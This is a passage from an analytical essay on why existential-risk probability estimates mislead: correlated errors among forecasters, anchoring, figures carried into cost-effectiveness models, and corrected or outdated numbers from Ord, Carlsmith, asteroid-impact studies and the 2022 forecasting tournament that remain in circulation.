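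A standard formula from statistics shows how much less. Suppose each of n estimates has an error with the same variance, σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/n, so averaging more of them steadily improves the result. If the errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective number of estimates is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally precise. Setting the two variances equal gives

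effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten estimates and r = 0.5, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Ten people whose errors are this closely related tell you slightly less than two people whose errors are independent. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. A hundred such estimates count as 1.98. If r is 1, as it is when writers copy the 19% from one another, any number of estimates counts as one.

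The formula assumes that all the estimates have the same error variance and are combined in a simple average. If one forecaster is far more reliable than the others, it would be better to give that forecaster more weight, and the effective number would change. A bigger difficulty is that r is the correlation between forecasters' errors, which nobody can measure without knowing the true probability of extinction. Any value of r is therefore a judgement. For ten estimates, r = 0.2 gives an effective number of 3.6 and r = 0.8 gives 1.2. Both are far below ten, which matters more than the exact figure.

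Disagreement among the estimates doesn't show that they are independent. Aird's figures for total risk over a century run from about 1% to 51%, but this spread reflects only the part of the error that differs from person to person. The part they share moves every estimate in the same direction and doesn't affect the spread. With ten estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5, a margin of error calculated from the spread in the usual way would typically be less than a third as wide as it should be.

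### Shared evidence and shared numbers

When informed people agree, that is usually a reason to believe them, even when they share sources. Climate scientists read the same journals and attend the same conferences, but their agreement that the planet is warming should not be discounted to the opinion of one or two people.

Agreement among climate scientists counts for so much because they mostly share evidence. Different groups have checked temperature records from ships, satellites and weather stations, and a scientist who found a serious mistake could show it to the others. Suppose instead that three geologists each work out an eruption rate from the same rock sample without seeing the others' results. They aren't fully independent, because a misleading sample would make all three wrong, but if they agree, the answer doesn't depend on one geologist's reading of the rock. If the second and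 third geologists have only read the first one's report and found the number reasonable, they have added very little. They might have caught an absurd figure, but they would probably have accepted a number twice as large as the one in the report.

One way to test whether repeated estimates are independent is to ask whether the later people would have given a different number if the first person had. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts the risk from mirror bacteria, a proposed kind of synthetic microbe, at 5%. A few colleagues remember the 5% when asked for their own view, others defer to the colleagues, and 5% becomes the moderate position. titotal suggests that if the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the norm instead. When a consensus depends on the first number in this way, how many people hold it isn't evidence that it is right.

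The example is invented, and in real communities the two kinds of sharing usually go together, because people who adopt a colleague's estimate have often heard the argument for it as well. One can sometimes separate them by asking people for both their own impression and their estimate after taking other people's views into account. Geoffrey Hinton has given both, above 50% for his own impression and 10–20% for the adjusted estimate. According to Aird's database, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gave an estimate of about 5% for one way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and described it as his opinion before updating on other people's views.

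For averaging several people's estimates, a person's first impression is more useful than their adjusted figure, because the adjusted figure already includes some of the other estimates, which the average would then count twice. The adjusted figure may well still be the better guide for the person who holds it.

Low estimates need the same scrutiny. James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. According to Aird's database, Fodor's estimate was a direct response to Ord, covered only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and was meant largely to show how far the two disagreed. Fodor asked readers not to take it very seriously. If a sceptic collected Fodor's figure and several others from people Fodor had persuaded, those figures would not be independent evidence, just as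 the forum member's four sources for the 19% were not.

### Seeing a number before giving one

People can also influence one another's estimates without meaning to defer to anyone. Guesses tend to stay close to the first number the guesser saw, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a classic experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the question.

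An expert's published estimate can anchor later ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people could anchor too strongly on the numbers in *The Precipice*, a danger that Ord's list of caveats doesn't explicitly mention. Researchers sometimes show forecasters earlier estimates, as in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where participants saw expert estimates before giving their final answers. Forecasters should know what others have found, but if their estimates then resemble the earlier ones, the resemblance doesn't confirm those earlier estimates.

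Surveys of AI researchers may have a milder version of this problem. By October 2023, when AI Impacts repeated its survey, newspapers and campaigners had been telling the public for months that half of AI researchers gave a 10% chance of extinction. Some respondents must have read that. The median on the loss-of-control question was 10% again. Opinion may not have changed, and the larger sample makes the result a more reliable measure of what researchers say, but it is less clear that the second 10% is new evidence about AI.

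Anchoring can create shared errors even among people who have never seen anyone else's estimate. titotal thinks anchoring best explains why college graduates' median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of a percentage, and points out that it could work in both directions. The examples of rare events that came with the request for odds may have pulled answers down, while asking for a percentage may have pulled them up, because people seldom use percentages below 1 in everyday life. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Each came from hundreds of people who mostly had no contact with one another, but the wording of the question may have pushed them all the same way.

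Adding respondents won't fix an error like that, but asking the question in several formats would at least reveal it. Anchoring on other people's numbers is easier to avoid. The organisers can collect everyone's first answer before showing them any earlier estimates, as facilitators do in the Delphi technique, and then publish the first answers alongside the revised ones. Beard and colleagues suggest anonymous online surveys to reduce the influence people have on one another at conferences, but doubt that this would be enough in a field where so many experts already know each other's views.

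## How quoted figures become inputs to calculations

People also use risk estimates in calculations. A donor who wants to compare pandemic research with malaria nets needs a probability to multiply. A warning such as "this is very rough" can't be multiplied, so it drops out of the calculation, and readers of the result see a cost per life saved without it.

### Calculating with Ord's figures

Ord attached more warnings to his estimates than most people do. He said they show only the right order of magnitude, and he asked readers of *The Precipice* not to take them as completely objective. But a modeller also needs to know how he built them.

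Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 already allows for the efforts he expects people to make. He wrote that figures based on business as usual would have been substantially higher. He compared humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove before they pull the trigger. That puts the risk without those efforts at about 1 in 3. The 1 in 6 figure is the right starting point for calculating what extra work would achieve, but subtracting the effect of work that governments and charities were going to do anyway counts that work twice.

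Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI is just as easy to misuse. Aird's database quotes Ord explaining it as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. A modeller who multiplies the 10% by the 50% chance of such AI arriving counts the 50% twice and gets 5%. Ord said that the 50% matches what typical AI experts and the public say, while for the 20% he pointed to how difficult the people working on the problem find it.

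Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, used estimates like these to work out how quickly a philanthropist should spend a fixed sum. Savings are useless if nobody is left to help, so a higher chance of extinction is a reason to spend sooner. Dickens put the annual chance of extinction at 0.0013% to 0.26% and described the essay's answers as extremely preliminary guesses.

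Keeping a 200-fold range was good practice, but it didn't reveal every problem. Aird commented under the essay that some of the inputs, apparently including the figures from Ord, Rees and Simpson, weren't estimates of extinction.

### What Aird's database keeps and loses

Aird started the database in 2020 partly in the hope that seeing many estimates together would keep readers from anchoring on one. The post that announced it, *Database of existential risk estimates*, says that the 2008 conference survey had influenced Aird's own change of career. Aird expected people to rely on Ord's figures in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years. According to CSER, the Cambridge centre where Rowe and Beard worked, the spreadsheet combined the studies reviewed by Beard and colleagues with estimates from elsewhere.

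The database preserves much of the context for each estimate. Each row describes the outcome, gives the year and the source, and records whether Aird had read that source properly. Conditional estimates have a separate sheet. The database omits the Stern Review's 0.1% because, according to a note, it "was not actually meant as an estimate".

An adapted copy has extra columns that convert estimates to yearly and century figures. Aird's notes mention only turning estimates into percentages, so somebody else may have added these columns. The copy converts Simpson's 0.2% a year to 18.14% a century, and Ord's "~17% (~1 in 6)" to 17.00%. In 2009, Willard Wells put the yearly chance of extinction at 0.3–0.4%. The copy uses the midpoint, 0.35%, to get 29.57% a century. Wells's full range gives 26% to 33% a century, so even the first digit is uncertain and the decimal places are not meaningful.

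Estimates with no stated period, such as Nick Bostrom's 25% or more, produce an error message in these columns and drop out of the average. Rees's odds for civilisation have a stated period, so they are included as 51.06%. Removing that row would lower the average from 18.2% to 13.5%.

In the notes to the current version, last updated in May 2023, Aird warns that most of the estimates come with little context and advises readers to check the originals. In a later comment on the announcement, Aird conceded that the database draws more attention to people's numbers than to their exact wording and the surrounding context. Aird connected this with "hedge drift", in which a claim loses its qualifications as people pass it on. The database still seems to be an improvement, since many people previously knew of only one survey.

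### Three routes to the price of a life-year

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked whether it is worth paying to reduce the chance that a biological catastrophe ends humanity. They used this formula:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is $250 billion, their rough estimate of the cost of bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards and maintaining them for a century. N is the expected number of catastrophes in a century, which for such a rare event is nearly equal to the probability of one. L is the number of life-years lost, about 10^16, because they assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for the next 1.6 million years. R is the share of the risk that the spending removes, which they set at 1%. With those values, the cost per life-year is $0.0025 divided by N.

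There are no past human extinctions to count, so they obtained N in three ways:

- **Survey:** They took the 2008 conference's medians for extinction by 2100, which were 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one.
- **Laboratory research:** They started from a risk assessment by the firm Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens starts a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to include other countries, and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe.
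- **Power law:** They extended the pattern of past terrorism and war, in which deadlier events are rarer, to events with more than five billion deaths and assumed that a tenth of these would lead to extinction. For war, they also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible a tenth of the time.

| Route | Risk per century | What the two figures stand for | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
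| Survey | 0.05%; 2% | Natural pandemic; engineered pandemic | $5; $0.125 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016%; 0.008% | Low estimate; high estimate | $1,600; $31 |
| Power law | 0.005%; 0.014% | War; terrorism | $50; $18 |

The highest cost is more than 12,000 times the lowest. The paper presents each pair of figures as a range, but only the laboratory figures are low and high estimates of the same thing. Natural and engineered pandemics are different hazards, as are war and terrorism, so someone estimating the total risk would add their figures.

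Even the laboratory range does not reflect the uncertainty in its weakest input. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 share "somewhat arbitrary" and meant it to be very conservative, but they used it for both the low and the high estimate. If the right share were 1 in 1,000, both costs would be ten times lower. The power-law estimate for terrorism is also sensitive to its exponent, and changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the risk about nine times smaller. *Database of existential risk estimates* reports, citing the appendix by Beard and colleagues, that the survey had only 13 participants.

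Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged most of this. They described the survey answers as probably unreliable, said that all their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and recommended more research before anyone spends large sums on the basis of such evidence. But their conclusion gives the cost of a life-year as "likely between 10 cents and 10s of dollars", a range that excludes the $1,600 figure.

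The figures changed again in Aird's database, where one row gives the yearly probability as between 1.6 × 10^-8 and 8 × 10^-5. The lower number is the paper's yearly minimum for laboratory research. The higher number is its maximum for a century, so the top of the range is a hundred times too high. Aird had marked the paper as unread, and the mistake may have come from the appendix by Beard and colleagues. Aird also guessed, with some doubt, that the row covered only natural pandemics.

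### What a tenfold error does

An invented example shows how an error in the probability affects the result. Suppose a modeller uses this formula:

benefit = probability × relative reduction × value

A hypothetical programme costs $10 million and would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by a thousandth of its current size. The catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and a modeller has found a published estimate that it has a 1% chance of happening this century. Using that estimate, the modeller calculates an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 80,000 lives saved, at $125 per life.

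If the true probability is 0.1%, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. The tenfold error in the probability makes the cost per life wrong by the same factor, because nothing else in the formula offsets it. A modeller who thought the probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% could have reported a cost of $12.50 to $1,250 per life. That range would have shown readers how little anyone knew, whereas the single figure of $125 makes the estimate look precise.

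The other inputs can be just as uncertain. If the relative reduction could also be ten times higher or lower, the extremes are $1.25 and $12,500. The relative reduction often has even less support than the probability. Aird's database includes a suggestion from 80,000 Hours that $100 billion might lower extinction risk by one percentage point, but Aird couldn't tell whether this was a real guess or an illustration. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% reduction is also an assumption.

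### Thorstad's objection to the inputs

A range helps only if its ends have some basis, and Thorstad thinks many inputs in this field have very little. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, he says he admires the effective altruism movement's insistence on evidence in global health but doesn't see the same kind of evidence behind its more speculative claims about the far future. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on biorisk)*, he notes that leading effective altruists put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at 1.0–3.3%. He considers this too high and collects a dozen reasons for doubt, drawing on sceptical experts in biosecurity and public health.

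The value in these calculations also depends on a probability. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting three common mistakes makes reducing existential risk look much less valuable. One mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk that other catastrophes could end humanity later. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 2)*, Thorstad finds this mistake in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model. They assumed that if humanity avoided the catastrophe they modelled, it would survive another 1.6 million years.

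If Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 applied to every century, humanity could expect to last only about another 600 years. Avoiding extinction now would then be worth roughly 2,700 times less than in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model, and their costs per life-year would range from about $330 to about $4 million. Humanity could expect to last 1.6 million years only if the risk fell to about 1 in 16,000 per century. A calculation that combines Ord's 1 in 6 with a very long future relies on such a fall, whether or not the modeller mentions it.

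Some of Thorstad's critics reply that even a small chance of a long future is enough. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad answers that the 1% itself needs an argument, however modest it sounds. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. His example is one in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would give it a probability below 10^-100. Most detailed stories about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities.

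### Why a rough number may still be worth using

Chappell (2024) argues in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* that rough estimates are better than none, because people who refuse to put a number on something often treat it as zero. A government that leaves engineered pandemics out of its budget has in effect decided that preventing them is worth nothing. In comments on Reflective Altruism's post, Chappell adds that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. On this view, Thorstad can't treat his low starting probabilities as the default and expect only his opponents to argue for theirs.

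Chappell is right that leaving a risk out of a calculation isn't neutral. But Thorstad does give probabilities, though very low ones, so the charge of implicitly setting the risk to zero mostly doesn't apply to him. Needing a number also doesn't make any particular number reliable. If one person says 1% and another says one in a billion, the calculation only turns their disagreement into two very different costs per life saved.

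### When a ranking survives

Many decisions require only a ranking of the options, and Stern conceded that Ord's numbers might still be useful for that. Even if every estimate is wrong, the ranking can be right, as long as the errors are too small to cancel out the differences between the options' estimates.

Suppose the invented programme has a rival that reliably saves lives for $3,000 each. At $125 per life, the programme is 24 times cheaper, so it would still be cheaper if the probability estimate were ten times too high, but not if it were a hundred times too high. The two cost the same per life at a probability of about 0.04%. Working out this break-even point is often more useful than arguing over the best estimate, because people who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 0.2% can agree that it is above 0.04%.

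In Ord's table, the estimate for AI is 100,000 times the estimate for asteroids, so the factor of 3 that he allows for error can't change their order. But the AI estimate is only about three times the estimate for engineered pandemics (1 in 30), and errors of that size could easily reverse the two.

Ranking dangers by probability is also different from ranking projects by cost-effectiveness. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an analysis in which a $1 billion asteroid defence system saves life-years for about $2.50 each. That is cheaper than five of the six costs in their own results, although asteroids are near the bottom of Ord's table.

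Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that an error in their $250 billion figure wouldn't change how biological threats rank against each other, because they used the same sum for every kind. But an error in the probability of extinction can change how biosecurity compares with ordinary healthcare. When they discounted future benefits at 1% or 5% a year, the survey figures gave a cost of $770 to $52,000 per life-year, below the $100,000 that rich countries typically consider reasonable. The other two ways of estimating the probability gave $110,000 to $16 million, so whether biosecurity is more cost-effective than healthcare depends on which estimate one believes.

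*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* used two models to compare preparing for such a loss with working on AI safety. The average cost-effectiveness in one model was about 300 times that in the other, but the confidence that additional money would do more good if spent on preparing for a loss of industry than on AI safety was similar in both. In one model, preparing for a 10% loss of industry was about as cost-effective as preparing for a global loss, while in the other it was about 30 times less cost-effective.

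Two versions of a model can rank risks in the same order and still disagree widely about their relative size. According to Aird's database, the researcher David Denkenberger estimated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by 0.29% a year, and the risk of a 10% shortfall in agriculture by 0.15%. Denkenberger had asked 31 researchers about the effects of a nuclear war and received seven answers, including his own. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051% and 0.00023%. Nuclear war is the larger risk in both versions, by a factor of about 2 in Denkenberger's and about 220 in Sandberg's. If reducing the agricultural risk cost a tenth as much as reducing the nuclear risk by the same proportion, preparing for food shortages would be the better use of money under Denkenberger's figures, and reducing the nuclear risk would be better under Sandberg's.

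*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) discusses the "optimizer's curse", a bias that arises when projects are ranked by their estimated value. Suppose ten projects are equally good, but each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. At least one project will almost certainly look ten times better than it is, and it will come top. A project with well-measured benefits can't come top through such a large error, so picking the highest estimate tends to favour the causes that people know least about.

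A calculation's result also depends on which interventions it compares. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, challenge the idea that anyone who cares equally about all generations must put preventing extinction first. In standard population models, they find other interventions with lasting social benefits, some of which are at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. A calculation that compares reducing extinction risk only with projects whose benefits soon fade would leave these out, even if its probability of extinction were exactly right.

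## Why corrected and outdated figures stay in use

A risk estimate used in a calculation is often several years old. Its author may since have found a mistake in it or changed their mind, or new data may have made it obsolete. The forecasters behind it may also have made other predictions at the same time, some of which have since proved right or wrong.

The only reason to quote a mistaken figure is to correct it. An estimate that has become outdated, because its author revised it or new evidence emerged, is still an accurate record of what somebody thought in 1994 or 2021. Quoting it does harm mainly when readers think it is current.

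### A missing zero in *The Precipice*

Ord's *The Precipice* gives the frequency of eruptions as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, as one every 80,000 years. The correct figure is one every 800,000 years, according to the errata page on the book's website. Ord had it right in an endnote but left out a zero in the main text. The table beside it has the same error, and its 1 in 800 per century should be 1 in 8,000.

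Two comparisons in the book were wrong as a result. Ord wrote that a supervolcanic eruption was about 100 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to threaten civilisation in the next century, and he now says "more than ten times". He also wrote that the probabilities for large stellar explosions were at least 3,000 times smaller than those for supervolcanoes, when the right factor is 300. A search for "80,000" would miss writers who repeat either comparison without mentioning eruption frequencies.

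Ord's estimate of existential risk from supervolcanoes, 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, doesn't change, because he derived it from the correct frequency. A reader who has heard only that Ord's volcano numbers were ten times too high could easily mistakenly lower this one to 1 in 100,000.

The correction affects how plausible Ord's estimate looks. For the risk to be 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 12 Toba-sized eruptions would have to cause an existential catastrophe at the misprinted frequency, but 8 in 10 would have to at the correct one. That seems high, given that our ancestors survived Toba. Ord may have allowed for damage from smaller eruptions, or for uncertainty about the frequency, since eruptions could be several times more common than a central estimate suggests. Either would lower the share required. But readers who compared the misprinted table with the estimate had no reason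 to ask why the share was so high.

### Carlsmith's 5%

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, published one of the most detailed arguments for taking AI risk seriously. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one kind of AI catastrophe into six steps, each of which had to happen by 2070. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

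1. People can build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans, at a bearable cost (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, over a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
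6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 he added notes to the abstract and introduction to report that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The calculation at the end of the paper still gives about 5%, so a reader who goes straight to it may come away with the old figure.

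Neither note says which of the six probabilities rose. Raising both of the 40% steps to 57% would double the total, but so would many other changes, with different implications. If the probability for step 3 rose, Carlsmith had become more worried about the technical problem, and if the one for step 5 rose, he had become more worried that people would fail to contain the damage. Anyone who wants to use the steps in a model has to keep the old numbers or guess at new ones.

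Some retellings include the revision. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a condensed version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the 5% in one sentence and the increase in the next. Someone who copies only the sentence with the conclusion will still quote 5%. The revised figure, "above 10%", is itself more than four years old, so it is a poor guide to what Carlsmith thinks now.

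### The odds of being killed by an asteroid

In January 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published a paper in Nature that compared the chance of dying in an asteroid or comet impact with the chances of dying in other ways. People usually quote the result as 1 in 20,000 over a lifetime, about the same as for a plane crash. The figure surprised readers because there was no authenticated record of a meteorite ever having killed anyone, as Ball pointed out in *Beware bolts from the blue* in The Independent. Nearly all the risk came from very large impacts, which are extremely rare but would kill people everywhere.

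Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) estimated in *The Impact Hazard*, a draft book chapter, that an impact large enough to kill more than a quarter of humanity happens about once in 500,000 years. If it kills exactly a quarter, each person's chance of dying this way is 1 in 2 million a year, or 1 in 20,000 over a century. They stressed that the energy needed for such a disaster was uncertain by at least a factor of ten. They also wrote that an impact of this size would not threaten the survival of the species, so the famous 1 in 20,000 figure was not an estimate of extinction risk.

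At the time, astronomers had found less than a tenth of the asteroids a kilometre across. The Spaceguard Survey, which NASA formally took on in 1998, aimed to find 90% of those larger than a kilometre. By early 2004, astronomers had found about 55% of them, according to *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004). Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit and found that it will miss the Earth for the next century, it no longer adds to the risk for people alive today.

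The estimated odds of being killed by an asteroid fell. The undated note *Harris on Terrorism and Asteroid Risks* started from 1,300 expected deaths a year, or lifetime odds of about 1 in 60,000, and lengthened the odds to about 1 in 100,000 because surveys had already dealt with half the risk. Chapman (2008), in *Meteoroids, Meteors, and the Near-Earth Object Impact Hazard*, reported that by 2007 Alan Harris, an asteroid specialist at the Space Science Institute, put them at 1 in 720,000. Morrison (2008), in the newsletter *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*, reprinted Harris's commentary from Nature, which estimated about 80 deaths a year from asteroids still undiscovered. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* quotes 91 deaths a year from a 2010 report by the US National Research Council.

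| Year | Large asteroids found | Lifetime odds of death by impact | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Under 10% | 1 in 20,000, as usually quoted | Chapman and Morrison's Nature paper |
| 2007 | About 75% | 1 in 720,000 | Chapman |
| 2008 | 79% | About 1 in a million (80 deaths a year) | Morrison |
| 2010 | Not given | About 1 in a million (91 deaths a year) | Scientific American |

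The last two odds assume a life of 80 years and the world population at the time. The charity evaluator GiveWell calls the 2010 report the most authoritative it knows of. Astronomers have found many more asteroids since then, so the present odds are probably even longer.

The risk estimate fell partly because of discoveries and partly because the surveys showed that asteroids between about 50 and 500 metres across are scarcer than scientists had assumed. Harris calculated that this scarcity alone cut the estimated risk from them to about a third, without any further discoveries.

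Estimates of the long-run rate of asteroid impacts have hardly changed. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) compared calculations spanning eighty years for asteroids over 140 metres and found them broadly similar. Chapman and Morrison's odds were reasonable for people who knew the average rate of impacts but not where most of the asteroids were, but astronomers have since located most of the big ones.

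The old odds also come in several versions. Chapman himself restated them in 2008 as 1 in 25,000. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* gives 1 in 40,000 over a hundred years, in a table "reprinted" from the 1994 paper. That figure matches a calculation elsewhere on the page that assumes one global disaster every million years, so somebody may have changed the table entry to fit. The page gives no odds from after the surveys. Dini's *Killer Rocks*, a 1998 column in a trade magazine for metal finishers, gave 1 in 20,000 over fifty years and credited a different book. Its yearly risk is four times the Planetary Society's.

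Even specialists can miss an update. Nugent and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they couldn't find any work since a 1994 paper that put the frequency of impacts in context. But in 2008 Harris had compared the risk with fireworks accidents, in the same journal as the 1994 paper, and in 2010 the National Research Council had compared it with shark attacks and earthquakes.

Their own result is easy to misquote. They simulated five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. From this they estimated about a 0.009% chance a year that an asteroid over 140 metres will hit somewhere on the planet, or roughly 1 in 155 over a 71-year life. They correctly say that such an impact is more likely than a particular person being struck by lightning. But "You're more likely to be killed by an asteroid than by lightning", which sounds similar, is false. On the American data they cite, the lifetime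 chance of being killed by lightning is about 1 in 160,000, around six times the chance of being killed by an asteroid on the 2010 figure.

### What the forecasters got right and wrong

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced another pair of widely quoted figures. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 0.03% for superforecasters and 1.1% for AI experts.

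The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 31 October 2022 as the date participants stopped updating. ChatGPT came out a month later, so a journalist who writes that superforecasters "put the risk at 0.38%" is using the present tense for an opinion formed before most people had heard of such chatbots.

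By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and in September the institute published a study of who had been right. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. The percentages here are the average probabilities each group had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

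| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all the questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both overestimated how fast green technology would advance, and the experts overestimated it more. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

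The four AI results are some evidence that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low, since a person who thought AI was safe partly because it was advancing slowly ought to be more worried now. But the results rose together, so they count as fewer than four separate mistakes. They also measure how capable AI is, and a forecaster who underestimated that could still be right that capable AI won't kill everyone. Since the risk estimate runs to 2100, a forecaster who expected the same progress a decade later might not change it much.

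The institute found no direct link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This is weak evidence in both directions, because 38 questions are a small test and many of the participants were similarly skilled. But superforecasters did not have the better record on these questions, which undercuts one common argument for trusting their lower figure.

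Another weakness of short-term scores as a guide to catastrophes is that someone who always predicts no disaster will score well until one happens. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur.

Waiting for the long-term forecasts to resolve won't help much either. An estimate of 0.38% implies a 99.62% chance that humanity will still be here in 2100, and an estimate of 3% implies a 97% chance. The ratio between these is 1.03, so seventy-eight years of survival would favour the lower estimate only very slightly. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

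### Why the old number lasts

All these updates are public, and several are easy to find. One reason the old figures stay in use is that references still lead to them. "Carlsmith 2021" can refer to either 5% or "above 10%", because Carlsmith revised the document without changing its title or date. A fact-checker who looks up an article's 5% will find it in the abstract and may well stop there. A reference to page 75 of Ord's book leads to the wrong frequency, and the right one is on a website that the fact-checker has to think to visit.

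Print makes this worse because libraries and readers will keep copies with errors for decades. The errata page lists some mistakes only for the hardback and trade paperback, such as an upper limit of 0.003% for one estimate of natural extinction risk that should be 0.005%, so other editions presumably don't contain them. It lists the Toba error for all editions.

The newer version of a figure is also usually harder to quote. The old comparison for asteroid risk, "as likely as dying in a plane crash", is memorable, while the newer "about as likely as dying in a fireworks accident" gives people little reason to mention asteroids. Anyone describing Ord's correction accurately has to explain that one number changed tenfold while another on the same subject did not change. The Stern Review's 0.1% and the LEAP survey's 23% also became harder to quote once people described them accurately.

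The outdated figure is sometimes the less frightening one. Chapman and Morrison's odds support the case for funding telescopes, but Carlsmith's 5% is useful to someone who wants AI risk to look small. The superforecasters' 0.38% has also been useful to sceptics, who have just as much reason as others to give its date.

### What happens after a retraction

Nobody seems to have counted how often writers repeat old risk figures after a correction. The nearest measurements are from medicine, where journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or badly wrong.

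Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider, in *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), studied 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research. They collected 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Authors wrote about the papers in much the same way before and after retraction, though the citations eventually stopped as the papers aged.

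Schneider and other colleagues had earlier studied citations of a single clinical trial report, which a journal retracted in 2008 because its author had falsified the data. In *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report* (2020), they found that 107 of the 112 later citations they examined didn't mention the retraction. Some authors may have finished their papers before the retraction, but that can't explain citations made a decade later.

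Corrections to risk estimates probably do no better than retractions of medical papers, and they may do worse. Publishers and databases mark retracted papers, but no database flags Carlsmith's note, and nobody could retract the 1994 asteroid odds, because there was nothing wrong with the paper. On the other hand, few people work on existential risk, and those who follow the field closely may hear of a revision quickly. A writer can also properly quote an old opinion with its date, which is different from citing a retracted paper. The medical studies show that formal, public corrections often fail to reach the people who cite a work, but they don't measure how often this happens with risk figures.

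### Language models as repeaters

More and more people now get such figures from a language model, which may have learned them from thousands of pages written before the correction. Three studies from 2025 measured related problems:

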